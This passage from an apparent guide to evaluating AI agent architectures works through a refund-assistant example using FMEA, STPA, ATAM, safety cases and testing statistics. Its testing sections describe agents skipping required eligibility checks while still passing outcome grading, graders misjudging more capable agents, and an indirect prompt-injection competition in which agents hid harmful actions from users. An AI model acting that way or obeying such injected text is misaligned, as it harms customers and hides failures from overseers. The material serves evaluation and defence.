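| Daily total | Counter resets when the service restarts | No limit on the day's losses | 9 | 1 | 8 | 72 |
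| Refund tool | Pays, but loses the confirmation | A retry may pay twice | 5 | 3 | 4 | 60 |

The withdrawn clause belongs at the top, but the ranking is less sensible further down. A faulty counter could cost the retailer more than any other failure in the table, yet it ranks below single mistakes by either model because someone judged it rare. The scores only show order, so a severity of 8 is not twice a severity of 4, and multiplying them gives a rough guide at best. The reviewer should read every row with a high severity, whatever its total. Teams can also have a language model draft the table. *AI- and Ontology-Based Enhancements to FMEA for Advanced Systems Engineering* (2025), a review of such tools, found that they speed up the writing and suggest new failure modes but score them inconsistently, so people still have to check the results.

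*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) adapts the method to AI under the name AI-FMEA. It links each failure mode to its typical causes, the signals that would reveal it and the controls that would limit it. It also covers failures outside the software, such as weak change control and automation bias, people's tendency to accept what a machine proposes. For the withdrawn clause, the signal is its absence from the retailer's list of policies in force, and the control is to block the payment. A failure mode for which the team can't name a signal is probably a silent failure.

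FMEA works well when a system's behaviour follows from the behaviour of its parts. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) lists the conditions for this: the parts operate independently, they behave the same alone as in the whole system, they aren't subject to feedback loops, and analysts can examine their interactions one pair at a time. Composed AI systems often break these conditions. Models that refuse harmful requests in chat refuse fewer once they have tools, and an assistant that reads its own notes has a feedback loop.

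### System-theoretic process analysis

System-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson and colleagues developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, looks for losses that can occur even when no part has failed. One example in the STPA handbook comes from the car ferries of Washington State. A rental company had fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled any car that moved while its engine was off. The devices worked as intended, but a ferry moves parked cars while their engines are off, so the devices disabled the rental cars on board. The ferries could not run again until enough tow trucks arrived.

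STPA has four steps. Analysts define the losses and hazards, model who controls what, identify the control actions that would be unsafe, and work out what could cause them.

A hazard in STPA is a state of the whole system that leads to a loss under worst-case conditions. Leveson and Thomas advise against naming individual parts at this stage, because doing so makes it easy to overlook other causes. The refund assistant has at least three hazards:

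- H1: The retailer has committed to a refund that it doesn't owe.
- H2: The retailer owes a customer a refund, but nobody is dealing with it.
- H3: One customer's personal data is in text that someone else can read.

Inverting each hazard gives a constraint. H2, for example, becomes the constraint that every refund the retailer owes must be either on its way or assigned to a named person.

#### The control loop

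The next step is to describe the system as a set of control loops. In each loop, a controller acts on a process and receives feedback about the result. For refunds, the main loop runs as follows:

1. The controller is the deciding model together with the orchestrator's checks. The process it controls is the payment of refunds.
2. Its control action is to issue a refund for an order.
3. Its feedback consists of the order record and any earlier refunds shown there. It also receives the customer's form and a policy clause.
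4. From these it forms a process model, which is its picture of the current situation: what the customer bought, what went wrong, what the retailer has already paid and what the policy allows. In the refund assistant, most of this picture is simply the text in front of the deciding model.
5. A control algorithm turns the picture into an action. Here that means the model's judgement plus a few fixed rules in code.

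Staff form a second control loop above this one. They approve refunds over £200, and can cancel queued refunds or switch the tool off. Their feedback is only what appears on their screens. The director of customer operations sets the limits and sees the daily totals. In STPA, these people are also controllers, so the same analysis covers their mistakes and the information they lack.

#### Six unsafe control actions

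The analysts ask whether each control action could be unsafe in four cases: when the controller doesn't give it; when the controller gives it; when it comes too early, too late or out of order; and when it stops too soon or lasts too long. For each unsafe case, they must state the controller, the type of error, the action, the context and the hazard. The context matters most because no engineer would include an action that was always unsafe.

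| Type | Unsafe control action | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Given | UCA-1: The assistant issues a refund when the policy in force doesn't allow one | H1 |
| Given | UCA-2: The assistant issues a refund when the retailer is already refunding the same item | H1 |
| Given, wrong amount | UCA-3: The assistant refunds a whole order when only one item qualifies | H1 |
| Not given | UCA-4: The assistant issues no refund when one is due, and no member of staff has the case | H2 |
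| Too early | UCA-5: The assistant refunds unwanted goods before the warehouse has them back | H1 |
| Too late | UCA-6: The assistant issues a refund after the date the retailer promised | H2 |

The question of duration applies only to continuous actions, such as a pause on the refund tool, and not to a single payment. Staff could lift the pause before anyone has fixed the fault.

The 24-hour reversal window is a safeguard, but it can cause UCA-2. Suppose the assistant accepts a refund for the kettle, and the payment is held for the 24 hours. That afternoon the customer phones to ask where the money is. The member of staff sees no refund on the order, because the record shows only completed payments, and pays £64 through the finance system. The next day, the held refund goes out as well. The tool added up all refunds on the order, as it should, but before the phone call. An FMEA table has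 no obvious row for this, because no component failed. The remedy is a shared record in which both the tool and the staff reserve an item before refunding it.

UCA-3 exposes a mistake in the stricter design. The form lets the model choose an order but not an item, and the refund tool takes the amount from the order record. If the customer bought the £64 kettle and a £45 toaster together, a claim for a cracked kettle lid would refund the full £109. The form should list items instead. With six items and four reasons, it would have 24 possible values, still too few to carry a hidden instruction.

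#### Tracing UCA-1 to its causes

The analysts find causes by working backwards from the unsafe action. Leveson and Thomas distinguish four reasons why a controller might act unsafely: it fails physically, its control algorithm is inadequate, another controller gives it an unsafe command, or its process model is wrong. In another of the handbook's examples, the software of the Mars Polar Lander spacecraft had a wrong process model. The software registered false signals from the leg sensors as a landing and shut down the engines 40 metres above the ground. Analysts must also consider correct commands that the system fails to carry out.

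For an undue refund, the search leads to retrieval, the model and the tool:

| Where | How the retailer ends up paying | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | The deciding model receives a withdrawn clause | Code checks the clause against the list of policies in force |
| Retrieval | The clause arrives without its exception for clearance items | The team keeps each clause and its exceptions in one chunk |
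| Model | The exception is in the text, but the model ignores it | Code checks whether the order record marks the item as clearance |
| Model | A new model version counts the 60 days from delivery instead of purchase | The team reruns a fixed set of cases before changing versions |
| Tool | Staff cancel the refund, but the tool has already sent it to the bank | The screen reports a cancellation only once the payment system confirms it |

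A better model would help with only one or two of these causes. The row about cancellation also matters for the earlier loss estimates, which assumed that staff could stop any refund during the reversal window.

#### What STPA costs, and its use on language models

Leveson and Thomas, who developed STPA, report that in every comparison with older methods it found all the causes those methods found and many more, and took much less time and money. Their handbook supports this strong claim mainly by referring to presentations at their workshops. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025) estimates that applying STPA to even a small system, with five components and 20 control actions, can produce 80 unsafe control actions and 320 loss scenarios. A reviewer with two days for the refund assistant could trace the refund actions fully and use only the four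 questions for the rest.

Researchers have only recently begun to apply STPA to advanced AI, according to *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026). One constraint in that paper requires a system's safeguards to match the capabilities and autonomy of the model it is running. If they don't match, the system must strengthen the safeguards or restrict the model. The retailer could apply this by returning to the £50 refund cap whenever it changes models and keeping the cap until it has tested the new one.

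*From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) applied STPA to a system in which language models call other software. The analysis treated data scientists' changes to those models as control actions and examined whether each change could be missing, incorrect, badly timed, out of order, continued too long or stopped early. The researchers found language models effective at working through this checklist. The retailer's developers are controllers in the same sense. They can install an update too late, or change the prompt before the refund tool is ready for it.

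Using a model for the analysis creates its own risks. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applied STPA to a tool that performs STPA with a language model. The hazards included unlogged model calls, a report emailed with unresolved validation errors, and a doctored system description that steers the analysis. These hazards came from the software around the model, as do several of the refund assistant's.

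### Scenario-based evaluation with ATAM

STPA finds only problems that lead to a loss on the list. A design can have none of these problems and still be too slow, too expensive or too hard to change. The Architecture Tradeoff Analysis Method (ATAM) covers these qualities. *ATAM* (Kazman, Klein and Clements, 2000) describes the method as a way to identify risks early and fairly cheaply, without trying to predict exactly how a system will perform.

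The evaluators first present the method. The project manager then explains the business goals, and the architect explains the design and its main approaches. Next, the evaluators and a few project members build a utility tree, which breaks a vague goal such as "reliable" into specific scenarios. They rate each scenario high, medium or low for importance and for difficulty, and check the design against the top-rated ones. A larger group, including users and maintainers, then proposes more scenarios and votes on them. The evaluators check the design against these too and present the results.

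ATAM uses three kinds of scenario. For the refund assistant, they might include these:

- Use case scenario: the legal department publishes a new damage policy at nine in the morning, and the assistant applies it within 15 minutes. (Importance high, difficulty high.)
- Growth scenario: the retailer opens an Irish shop with its own policies, and the team adds them in under three weeks. (Importance medium, difficulty medium.)
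- Exploratory scenario, which deliberately pushes the design past its limits: a product recall brings ten times the usual number of refund requests in one day. (Importance medium, difficulty high.)

Reviewers can find the failure in the use case scenario by asking when the search index updates. If it updates at midnight and 500 requests arrive evenly through the day, the system uses the old policy for about 310 of them. If it updates every 15 minutes, that number falls to about five. The update interval is therefore a sensitivity point, meaning a setting that strongly affects some quality of the system.

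The interval is also a tradeoff point, because changing it improves one quality and harms another. Frequent updates keep the policies current, but each update is another chance for a faulty rebuild like the one that spoiled a system's answers for eleven days. The £200 approval threshold is also a tradeoff point, because lowering it catches more bad refunds until staff run out of time to review them all. FMEA and STPA could lead a reviewer to either setting, but they don't cover how a remedy affects other qualities.

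ATAM depends heavily on who attends. If nobody from the phone team is there, the other participants may not know that customers call about refunds they have already requested in the chat.

### AgentArcEval and the Luna tax copilot

*AgentArcEval* (Lu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) adapts ATAM to agents. Its co-authors include Rick Kazman, who helped to develop the original method. The team argues that older methods fall short for three main reasons. An agent breaks a user's goal into steps while it runs, so evaluators can't check every requirement in advance. It also makes some trade-offs itself, such as cost against convenience, so the architect controls them mainly through guardrails. And it keeps changing after launch, so old findings can stop being true. The team drew on its own projects and on 119 studies of architecture evaluation selected from 1,080 search results.

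Either the project's own architects or outside experts can carry out the evaluation, early in a project, before deployment, after deployment or continuously. They need six inputs:

- a project specification with the agent's goals and intended setting
- an architecture specification with the main design decisions
- the laws, standards and policies that apply
- a catalogue of general scenarios, which the paper supplies
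- data from live operation, if the system is already running
- the views of the people with a stake in the project

The evaluators first clarify the agent's goals and review the governance requirements, then derive quality and guardrail requirements from both and review the current architecture. At design time, they write scenarios specific to the system's context and rank them. Once the system is running, they monitor its risks and update and re-rank the scenarios. In both cases, they analyse the architecture against the scenarios and produce a trade-off analysis, a list of risks and recommended improvements.

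Every scenario has six parts. The policy change at the retailer would look like this:

| Part | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Who or what causes the event | The legal department |
| Stimulus | The event itself | It publishes a new damage policy |
| Environment | The conditions at the time | A busy morning after Christmas |
| Artefact | The parts of the agent affected | Index, retriever and memory |
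| Response | What the agent should do | Apply the new policy and hand unclear cases to staff |
| Response measure | How to tell whether it did | No decision uses the old policy after 15 minutes |

The response measure is the most useful part of a scenario, because without it reviewers can't tell whether the system meets the scenario. The catalogue contains one general scenario for each of eleven quality attributes: accuracy, adaptability, efficiency, privacy, security, fairness, availability, observability, transparency, safety and contestability (whether people can challenge a result). Lu and colleagues included only situations that had occurred in a real deployment.

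They tried the method on Luna, an assistant that gives tax professionals recommendations with references to the Australian Taxation Office's legal database. They and Luna's team selected seven of the eleven attributes. The review set a target for each and changed the design where it fell short.

| Attribute | Target | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 95% accurate answers, 95% correct references | One chunk for each question in a tax ruling, instead of the whole web page; a reranker for the search results |
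| Adaptability | 99% of valid feedback leads to a correct update | A memory that stores users' feedback |
| Efficiency | Under one second for a question answered before | A search of the memory for earlier answers, which Luna then checks against current law |
| Transparency | 95% of users understand the explanation, 95% correct references | A list of legal sources and the model version with each answer |
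| Observability | A log of every query, answer and item of feedback | A logging layer that also records each component's input and output |
| Contestability | Experts resolve every disputed case within 48 hours | The memory also tracks how each dispute is going |
| Privacy | The system filters 99% of sensitive data | Guardrails on all components, where previously only the user's prompt had one |

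In the review, Luna's team also decided against generating several prompts per question and against using a knowledge graph, a database of linked facts, because of the cost. It accepted the reranker's extra cost and delay for the sake of accuracy. Such a record is useful to a reviewer because it shows which problems the team knew about and chose to accept.

The method led to specific changes that Lu and colleagues considered useful. The paper doesn't establish that Luna improved, because the percentages are targets and no measurements against them are reported. Lu and colleagues also didn't compare the method with a different one or with an ordinary design meeting. Two of the nine authors work at Empathetic AI, the company behind Luna.

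The choice of attributes also left gaps. The seven did not include security or safety, although Luna handles clients' financial data. The team collected rulings every week but had collected legislation only once, reasoning that it hadn't changed since. The new check on remembered answers presumably can't be more current than Luna's own copy of the law, so after an amendment Luna could have the same problem the retailer had with the withdrawn policy. A growth scenario about a new tax act might have revealed this. The memory deserves its own STPA, because reusing an earlier answer is safe only if the new client's circumstances are the same.

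### Can design analysis cover a system that chooses its own steps?

The stricter refund assistant is easy to analyse because it follows a nearly fixed path. The original version could follow about a million different ten-step sequences, and critics can reasonably object that no design review could examine them all. Lu and colleagues themselves note that an agent may assemble a different structure for every request.

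With STPA, the reviewer asks in which contexts an action would be unsafe. The answer doesn't depend on the steps that led there, so the reviewer doesn't need to examine the sequences. For the original assistant, four tools and four types of error give 16 questions, though some have several answers. A second refund for the same kettle is wrong whether it comes after three steps or ten. If code outside the model blocks that refund, the reviewer doesn't need to predict how the model might reach it.

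*Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) applies this approach to a calendar agent that can list events, change them and send email. In the example, a user books an appointment for treatment of a sexually transmitted disease that overlaps with a work meeting. The agent moves the meeting and mentions the appointment in its email to colleagues, even though no attacker is involved and each tool works.

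Following steps adapted from STPA, analysts list the people affected and what each values, then use those values to identify losses and the requirements for preventing them. They then rewrite the requirements as rules that code can enforce. One rule forbids any email containing information that must be kept private from its recipient. Another requires an email to every attendee directly after each change to an event. A rule can block an action, require it, allow it without asking the user, or allow it only after the user confirms. The user therefore has to confirm only actions that could cause a real loss, which should reduce approval fatigue.

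Doshi and colleagues modelled the agent in Alloy, a language for checking designs with logic. The checker went through every possible sequence of steps up to a set length. It quickly found leaks in the design without the rules but none once they were added, and ordinary rescheduling still worked. This directly answers the objection for the modelled system, but the result is preliminary. They checked a formal model, not a running agent, and the guarantee holds only if every piece of data carries the right privacy label.

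STPA works less well for agents with very general tools. Actions such as "run this command" or a click on a screen have no fixed meaning, so nobody can list the contexts in which they are unsafe. For much the same reason, Doshi and colleagues limit their proposal to agents built for a specific task. A reviewer who can't complete the STPA table for a tool has good grounds to ask for a narrower one.

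Design analysis also can't cover hazards that nobody has imagined. The National Academies point out that systems in open environments will meet new situations even within their intended use. Developers can test how well a system detects the new situations they know about, but they can't check before deployment whether those resemble the ones it will meet later. Their report deals mainly with machine learning in systems such as vehicles and robots, but customers are at least as unpredictable as traffic. Staff therefore have to continue the analysis after launch and add each surprise to the tables.

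FMEA can help sort those surprises. Boston, Hanson and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable*, ran an early-stage auditing agent 220 times on invented documents, some containing planted errors. Fixed rules, using severity classes adapted from FMEA, sent 243 of the monitors' critical findings to people and left 10,210 less serious ones to automatic tracking. The monitors couldn't distinguish runs with planted errors from clean runs, because faults in the connections between the system's parts hid the difference. One of those faults appeared in every run. The study covers one unfinished system with known defects, but it suggests that a team should fix the connections in its design before measuring an agent's individual mistakes.

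### From findings to a safety case

By this point, the reviewer has several tables of hazards and remedies, and the owner has to use them to decide whether the system is safe enough. A safety case sets out the reasoning as an argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a specific use in a specific setting. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) traces the idea to the UK nuclear industry, which adopted it in 1965 after the Windscale fire of 1957. Railways and offshore oil production adopted it later, also after accidents.

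BIG stands for balanced, integrated and grounded. Habli and colleagues, at the University of York, want AI safety cases to weigh safety against other values, to connect technical claims with social ones, and to build on established safety practice. Their structure has four linked arguments, which would cover the following for the refund assistant:

- The ethics argument asks who benefits and who bears the remaining risk. If the retailer prevents bad payouts by declining every doubtful claim, honest customers with unusual problems pay for its safety.
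- The system argument covers the hazards and controls of the whole assistant, both within its intended use and outside it. Outside might mean a message in Welsh or an hour without the payment service.
- The argument for a purpose-specific model covers a model's fitness for one task, such as filling in the form.
- The argument for a general-purpose model covers the underlying model's capabilities and safeguards. The developer's system card belongs here.

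Habli and colleagues suggest that a team could justify its use of retrieval in the argument for the purpose-specific model. This is only partly right for the refund assistant. The model may read policies perfectly while the hazard comes from how the legal department withdraws them, which belongs in the system argument.

The system argument starts from hazards and turns them into requirements. In one of the York examples, a satellite uses AI to detect wildfires. One hazard is that emergency services miss a fire, so the system must identify 95% of the active fires that the satellite captures, locate each within 200 metres, and inform the services within three hours of the fire starting. False alarms must not exceed the existing alert service's average of 52 a month. The retailer could set its own limit the same way, by measuring how often staff currently pay refunds that aren't due.

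Part of the resulting case might look like this:

| Claim | Why it should hold | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| No refund relies on a withdrawn policy | Code checks each clause against the list of policies in force | A test with a withdrawn clause; proof that the legal department keeps the list current |
| The retailer never refunds an item twice | The tool and the staff reserve items in one shared record | A test with simultaneous requests through both routes |
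| Bad refunds can't exceed £25,000 a day | The tool refuses payments beyond the daily total | A test in which the service restarts halfway through the day |

The reasoning that connects evidence to a claim is easy to leave out. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) criticise a published template for an AI safety case that attaches evidence directly to a claim without explaining why it supports the claim. For example, a test showing no double refunds in 1,000 chats doesn't cover the phone line, and writing out the reasoning makes that gap visible.

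The York structure also includes a separate argument about confidence at points where the case could be weak. The most important point here is whether the team has found all the hazards. The retailer can't prove this, but it can record which methods the team used, who took part and which parts of the system they skipped. If the record shows that the phone team was absent, a later reader will know to look for hazards that the phone team might have noticed.

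There is little evidence that safety cases make systems safer. Habli and colleagues acknowledge that industries adopt safety cases largely because they seem sensible, and that they can turn into paperwork, a danger that a review highlighted after the loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft in 2006. Feakins and colleagues, two of whom also do safety research at York, call this "paper safety" and think that safety cases for the most advanced AI models risk it by concentrating on the decision to deploy. They argue that an aircraft is safe because of decisions engineers made throughout its development, not merely because it didn't crash in testing.

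For the retailer, this means starting the safety case with the first design instead of the week before launch. More critical and novel systems need more detailed cases, so a few pages should be enough for a refund assistant with a low cap. At the design stage, most of the evidence column will be empty, and the team can use the gaps as a list of tests to run.

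## Testing the behaviour of the whole system

The evidence column of the retailer's safety case is still mostly empty, and much of the missing evidence can come only from tests of the assembled assistant. An end-to-end test sends a request through the whole system, as a customer would, and examines what happens. Component tests miss some of this because the team chooses the inputs for each component. A reading test, for example, might pair a tidy policy clause with a clear question, but in the assembled system the model reads whatever the retriever returned.

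However, an end-to-end test doesn't show which component caused a failure. If a customer with a cracked kettle gets no refund, the fault could lie with the retriever, either of the two models or the payment tool. Errors also travel between components, as *HPFA* (2026) points out, so a failure may become visible in a component that didn't cause it. The team needs end-to-end tests to measure how often the assistant fails, but it also needs other methods to find the causes.

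### Grading the outcome and grading the trace

Outcome grading compares the final state of the world with the expected one. In the kettle example, the payment records should show a single refund of £64 to the original card. Code can make this comparison regardless of the steps the agent took.

Trace grading examines the steps an agent takes, which is necessary because a run can break a rule and still end correctly. *trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) simulates a support desk much like the refund assistant. The desk's written procedure requires an eligibility check before any refund, but its refund tool pays without one, as a real payment system would. In some test runs, the agent skips the check and refunds a full-price order that happens to qualify. Outcome grading passes these runs because the customer receives the right amount and the same reply as in a correct run. If the agent skipped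 the check for a customer who didn't qualify, the tool would pay that refund too.

Runs that reach the right outcome but break rules along the way appear to be common. *Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) re-examined three models' successes on τ-bench, a public benchmark that simulates customer service for a shop and an airline. Between 27% and 78% of the successes violated at least one of six requirements. Counting those runs as failures cut GPT-5's success rate on the retail tasks from 79% to 58%. Mistral-Large-3's rate fell from 68% to 16%, putting it behind Kimi-K2-Thinking, which it had beaten on outcomes alone. Some of the requirements, such as answering every question, concern good service more than rules. A model graded the runs, but people who checked all 131 flagged airline runs agreed with about 94% of the flags. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) found a procedural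 violation in 48 of 58 runs with a perfect outcome score, though the agent was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, now an old model.

The retailer should list the few steps that matter whatever the result, such as checking the policy against the list of policies in force before paying. Code can look for each of these steps in the trace. Grading every run against one reference path would be too strict. Mohammadi tried a rule that required the agent to call tools in a set order. It caught all 50 runs in which the agent had called the wrong tool, but it also flagged 27 of 47 runs by a real agent that had broken none of the other rules.

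### When a model does the grading

It is hard to write code that checks whether an email promises something the policy doesn't offer, so teams often use a second language model as a grader. The grader makes mistakes too, and the team has to measure them.

Mohammadi planted one fault in each of 300 copies of correct runs. A grader with 14 billion parameters saw only the customer's request and the final reply. In four categories, the faults left the reply unchanged, so the grader couldn't have detected them. It still flagged between 34% and 76% of the faults in those categories, but it flagged the correct originals just as often. The difference between the two rates, which shows how well the grader detects faults, was zero.

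The same model did much better when given every step and instructions to check each one. It flagged every fault in those four categories and none of 100 correct runs. However, it mostly missed invented promises in the reply. It always caught one of the four planted sentences but caught the other three only once in 42 runs. Eight simple rules in code caught every fault in four of the six categories with no false alarms. This suggests using code wherever a rule can be written down and a model for the rest.

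False alarms matter more when faults are rare. The grader that saw only replies flagged a third of the correct runs. If 5% of runs were faulty, only about 9% of its flags would be right, and staff would soon stop reading them.

A grader can also record a problem without the system acting on it. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) studied a deployed agent that takes food and drink orders. In one batch of test conversations, human reviewers found nine recurring problems, and the automatic quality gate caught two of them. In a batch of 100, they confirmed 23 defects and the gate caught none. Yet in a set of 220 conversations, the grader had noted a suspected bug in 125. Its form offered only three categories (intent, brand voice and personalisation), so it filed 113 of its 114 notes about order confirmations and shopping carts under "brand voice". The gate didn't use those scores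 anyway, because its developers had connected it only to crashes and a few fixed checks. An architecture reviewer can find this kind of fault by planting a bad run and checking whether the gate stops the release.

Teams sometimes correct for a grader's known errors. If the grader passes a share $s$ of good runs and a share $f$ of bad ones, and it passes a share $q$ of all runs, the estimated success rate is

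$$\hat{p} = \frac{q - f}{s - f}.$$

With $s = 95\%$, $f = 20\%$ and $q = 87.5\%$, the estimate is 90%. The correction works only while $s$ and $f$ stay the same. Suppose a new model succeeds just as often but writes more convincing replies when it fails, so the grader passes 50% of its bad runs. Then $q$ rises to 90.5%, and the formula gives 94% with the old values of $s$ and $f$. The true success rate is still 90%, but the uncorrected score has risen by three points and the corrected score by four.

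Li (2026), in *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, found this problem in 35 public submissions of one coding agent, most of which differed in the underlying model. Li compared the graders' verdicts with the results of the code's own tests. The graders accepted failed code more often when it came from a more capable agent. Correcting for the error rates measured on the previous version increased the error in comparing two versions from 3.8 to 19.5 percentage points. Li recommends checking a sample of the current version's outputs, and *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) adds that the sample should be random. At the retailer, staff could grade 100 random runs of each new version themselves and compare their verdicts with the grading model's.

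### How many runs are enough

A single good run is weak evidence. If each run succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, all of $k$ runs succeed with probability $p^k$. At 90% per run, eight out of eight succeed only

$$0.9^8 \approx 43\%$$

of the time. A customer who writes eight times therefore has a better than even chance of at least one wrong result.

A test without failures doesn't show that the failure rate is zero. If the true rate is $f$, the chance of seeing no failures in $n$ independent runs is $(1-f)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $f$ at which that chance drops to 5%:

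$$f = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

With no failures in 300 runs, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 1%, and a single failure raises it to about 1.6%. At 500 refunds a day, a 1% failure rate would mean five wrong refunds a day, which 300 clean runs don't rule out. Ruling out a failure rate of one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 clean runs. For rare and expensive failures, a limit in code, such as a cap on the daily refund total, is better protection than more testing.

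These formulas assume that runs are independent, but repeated runs of the same case usually are not. In Cao and colleagues' study, GPT-5 succeeded in 79% of its retail runs. If the runs had been independent, it would have succeeded in all four attempts on 39% of the tasks and in at least one on 99.8%. The actual figures were 58% and 92%. The failures were concentrated in certain tasks, and the model failed all four attempts at some of them.

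Repeating a case therefore gives information about that case and little about others. If the retailer tests 30 kinds of request ten times each and sees no failures, it has 300 runs but only 30 kinds of request, so the upper bound on the share of kinds that always fail is nearly 10%. The runs are also not independent if they all use the same search index, because tests on a good index don't show what happens after a faulty rebuild. When notes from one run can influence the next, the team should test sequences of requests from the same customer as well as single requests.

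### Twelve measures of reliability

Two assistants with the same success rate can differ in ways that matter for a launch. One might always fail on clearance items, which staff could handle, while the other fails at random. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) draws on fields such as aviation and nuclear power to define twelve reliability metrics in four dimensions. The last column of the table applies each dimension to the refund assistant.

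| Dimension | Metrics | What the retailer would test |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Same outcome on repeated runs; same mix of actions; same order of actions; similar cost and time | Whether the same complaint gets the same decision tomorrow |
| Robustness | Performance with tool faults, with changed data formats and with reworded requests | Whether "smashed" and "damaged" lead to the same refund |
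| Predictability | Calibration (whether 80% confidence means 80% success); discrimination (whether confidence is higher for successes than for failures); the Brier score, which combines both | Whether the orchestrator can use the model's confidence to send doubtful cases to staff |
| Safety | Share of runs that break no constraint; severity when a run does break one | How often the assistant pays the wrong amount, and how much it costs |

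The metrics are meant to be separate from accuracy. For outcome consistency, if $\hat{p}_t$ is the share of successful runs on task $t$, the score over $T$ tasks is

$$C = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}(2\hat{p}_t - 1)^2.$$

A task that always succeeds or always fails in five runs scores 1, while one that succeeds in four of the five scores only 0.36.

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on 165 general assistant tasks from the GAIA benchmark and 26 airline tasks from τ-bench. They left out the other 24 airline tasks because earlier work had found errors in them. Those errors are also a reason for some caution about other τ-bench results. They ran each task five times, reworded the instructions five ways, and made tools fail with a probability of 20%.

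Accuracy rose substantially over those two years, but overall reliability improved only a little, with moderate gains on τ-bench and barely visible ones on GAIA. Models that could solve a task often failed it on another attempt, even with the sampling temperature set to zero wherever the provider allowed it. They tended to choose the same kinds of action each time but in a different order. Most coped well with broken tools and changed formats, but many gave different results when someone rephrased the instructions. A team that tests only for technical faults could miss this weakness.

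The most common safety violation on τ-bench was a wrong charge or refund, which supports having code take the amount from the order record. The recent models' confidence was better calibrated, but on GAIA it didn't separate successes from failures any better than before. The retailer should therefore test the model's confidence on its own cases before using it to decide which refund requests go to staff.

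A better model may not make an agent more consistent, unless the agent stops failing altogether. Rabanser and colleagues found that smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones, or more so. Their results come from two benchmarks with one scaffold each, and a model graded the safety violations. The newest models in the study, such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, are no longer the latest. The protocol is probably more useful to the retailer than the scores, because the team can run it on its own assistant. Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of the overall score because an average could hide a rare but severe failure.

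### Testing against an attacker

Average rates are also misleading when someone is trying to make the system fail, because an attacker tries different wordings until one works and then keeps using it.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against agents built on 13 models. In most of the 41 scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent carried out the harmful action and its reply gave no sign of it. In one scenario, the agent marked an email about a critical deadline as read and left it out of the summary it gave the user. Success rates per attempt ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The number of successes grew roughly in line with the number of attempts, so participants weren't running out of attacks that worked.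 At 0.5%, an attacker can expect one success in 200 attempts, and a program could make that many in an afternoon.

The participants had an advantage over most real attackers because they could see the conversation so far and knew which action to trigger, but they had only one turn to do it. Newer models are more resistant. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that its Mythos 5 model had the best result so far on a prompt injection benchmark by Gray Swan, the company that ran the competition. According to its system card, the later Mythos 5.1 is Anthropic's most robust model yet on an external benchmark for indirect injection.

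The system around the model greatly affects how often attacks succeed. In Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4.6 from February 2026, reported by VentureBeat, none of 200 attempts succeeded in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a graphical interface without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the breach rate after 200 attempts was 78.6%. With safeguards, the rate after 200 attempts was still 57.1%. Independent attempts with a 17.8% chance of success each would have reached 86% after ten, so some cases must have been much harder to break than others.

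For the refund assistant, the reviewer should ask in what share of scenarios at least one attempt succeeded, and how many attempts the testers had. Success should be judged from the payment and email logs. After each fix, the testers need to test again, this time knowing how the fix works.

### Finding the component at fault

Once the team knows how often the assistant fails, it can look for the cause by replacing one component at a time with a perfect stand-in. For retrieval, a person picks the right clauses by hand, and everything else runs as usual. With the made-up success rates from earlier, the original assistant succeeds in 89.4% of runs. Perfect retrieval would raise this to 94.1%, perfect reading to 92.2%, perfect tool calls to 91.2% and a perfect tool to 90.3%. The team should therefore work on retrieval first. It would need about 530 separate runs of each version for an 80% chance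 of detecting the gain from perfect retrieval, but usually fewer if it ran both versions on the same requests.

A replay needs fewer runs because it starts from failures that have already happened. The team loads the trace of a failed run, corrects one step and lets the system continue from there. *DeFA* (2026) uses the same idea to define a root cause as a step where a correct alternative was possible and would have turned the failure into a success. In one example, an agent fetches a table of film rankings at step 12, misuses it at step 16 and gives a wrong count at step 19. The root cause is step 16, because the table was fine and the wrong count resulted from misusing it. DeFA has a model estimate what would have happened, while the retailer can rerun the steps to find out.

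Replays need a control, because a failed run may succeed the second time by chance. Suppose 8 of 40 failed runs succeed when the team replays them unchanged, and 26 succeed when it inserts the current policy clause. Subtracting 8 from 26 gives a best estimate of 18 failures caused by wrong retrieval. The team also needs complete traces and a test copy of the payment system. Xu notes that without these, randomness and changing tools make agents hard to debug.

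A failure can have more than one cause. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026), a benchmark for this kind of analysis, assigns a failure to the earliest step at which it became inevitable. If a checker was supposed to catch the error and didn't, the benchmark assigns the failure to the checker. By that rule, the retailer's checker would be at fault for every refund under the withdrawn policy. The reviewer should record both causes, because improving the checker would not stop the retriever from supplying the wrong text.

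*Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026), a survey, reports that even frontier models have had very low accuracy when reading a trace to identify the faulty step. The team can still use a model's suggestion to choose which step to correct first in a replay.

Fault injection, which Paul and Nandy used to test their defences, starts with a known fault and traces its effects. The retailer could put last year's damage clause back into a test index and send the assistant 50 requests that depend on it. If the assistant pays any of them under the old clause, the check against the list of policies in force isn't working.

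### Two harmless changes that are harmful together

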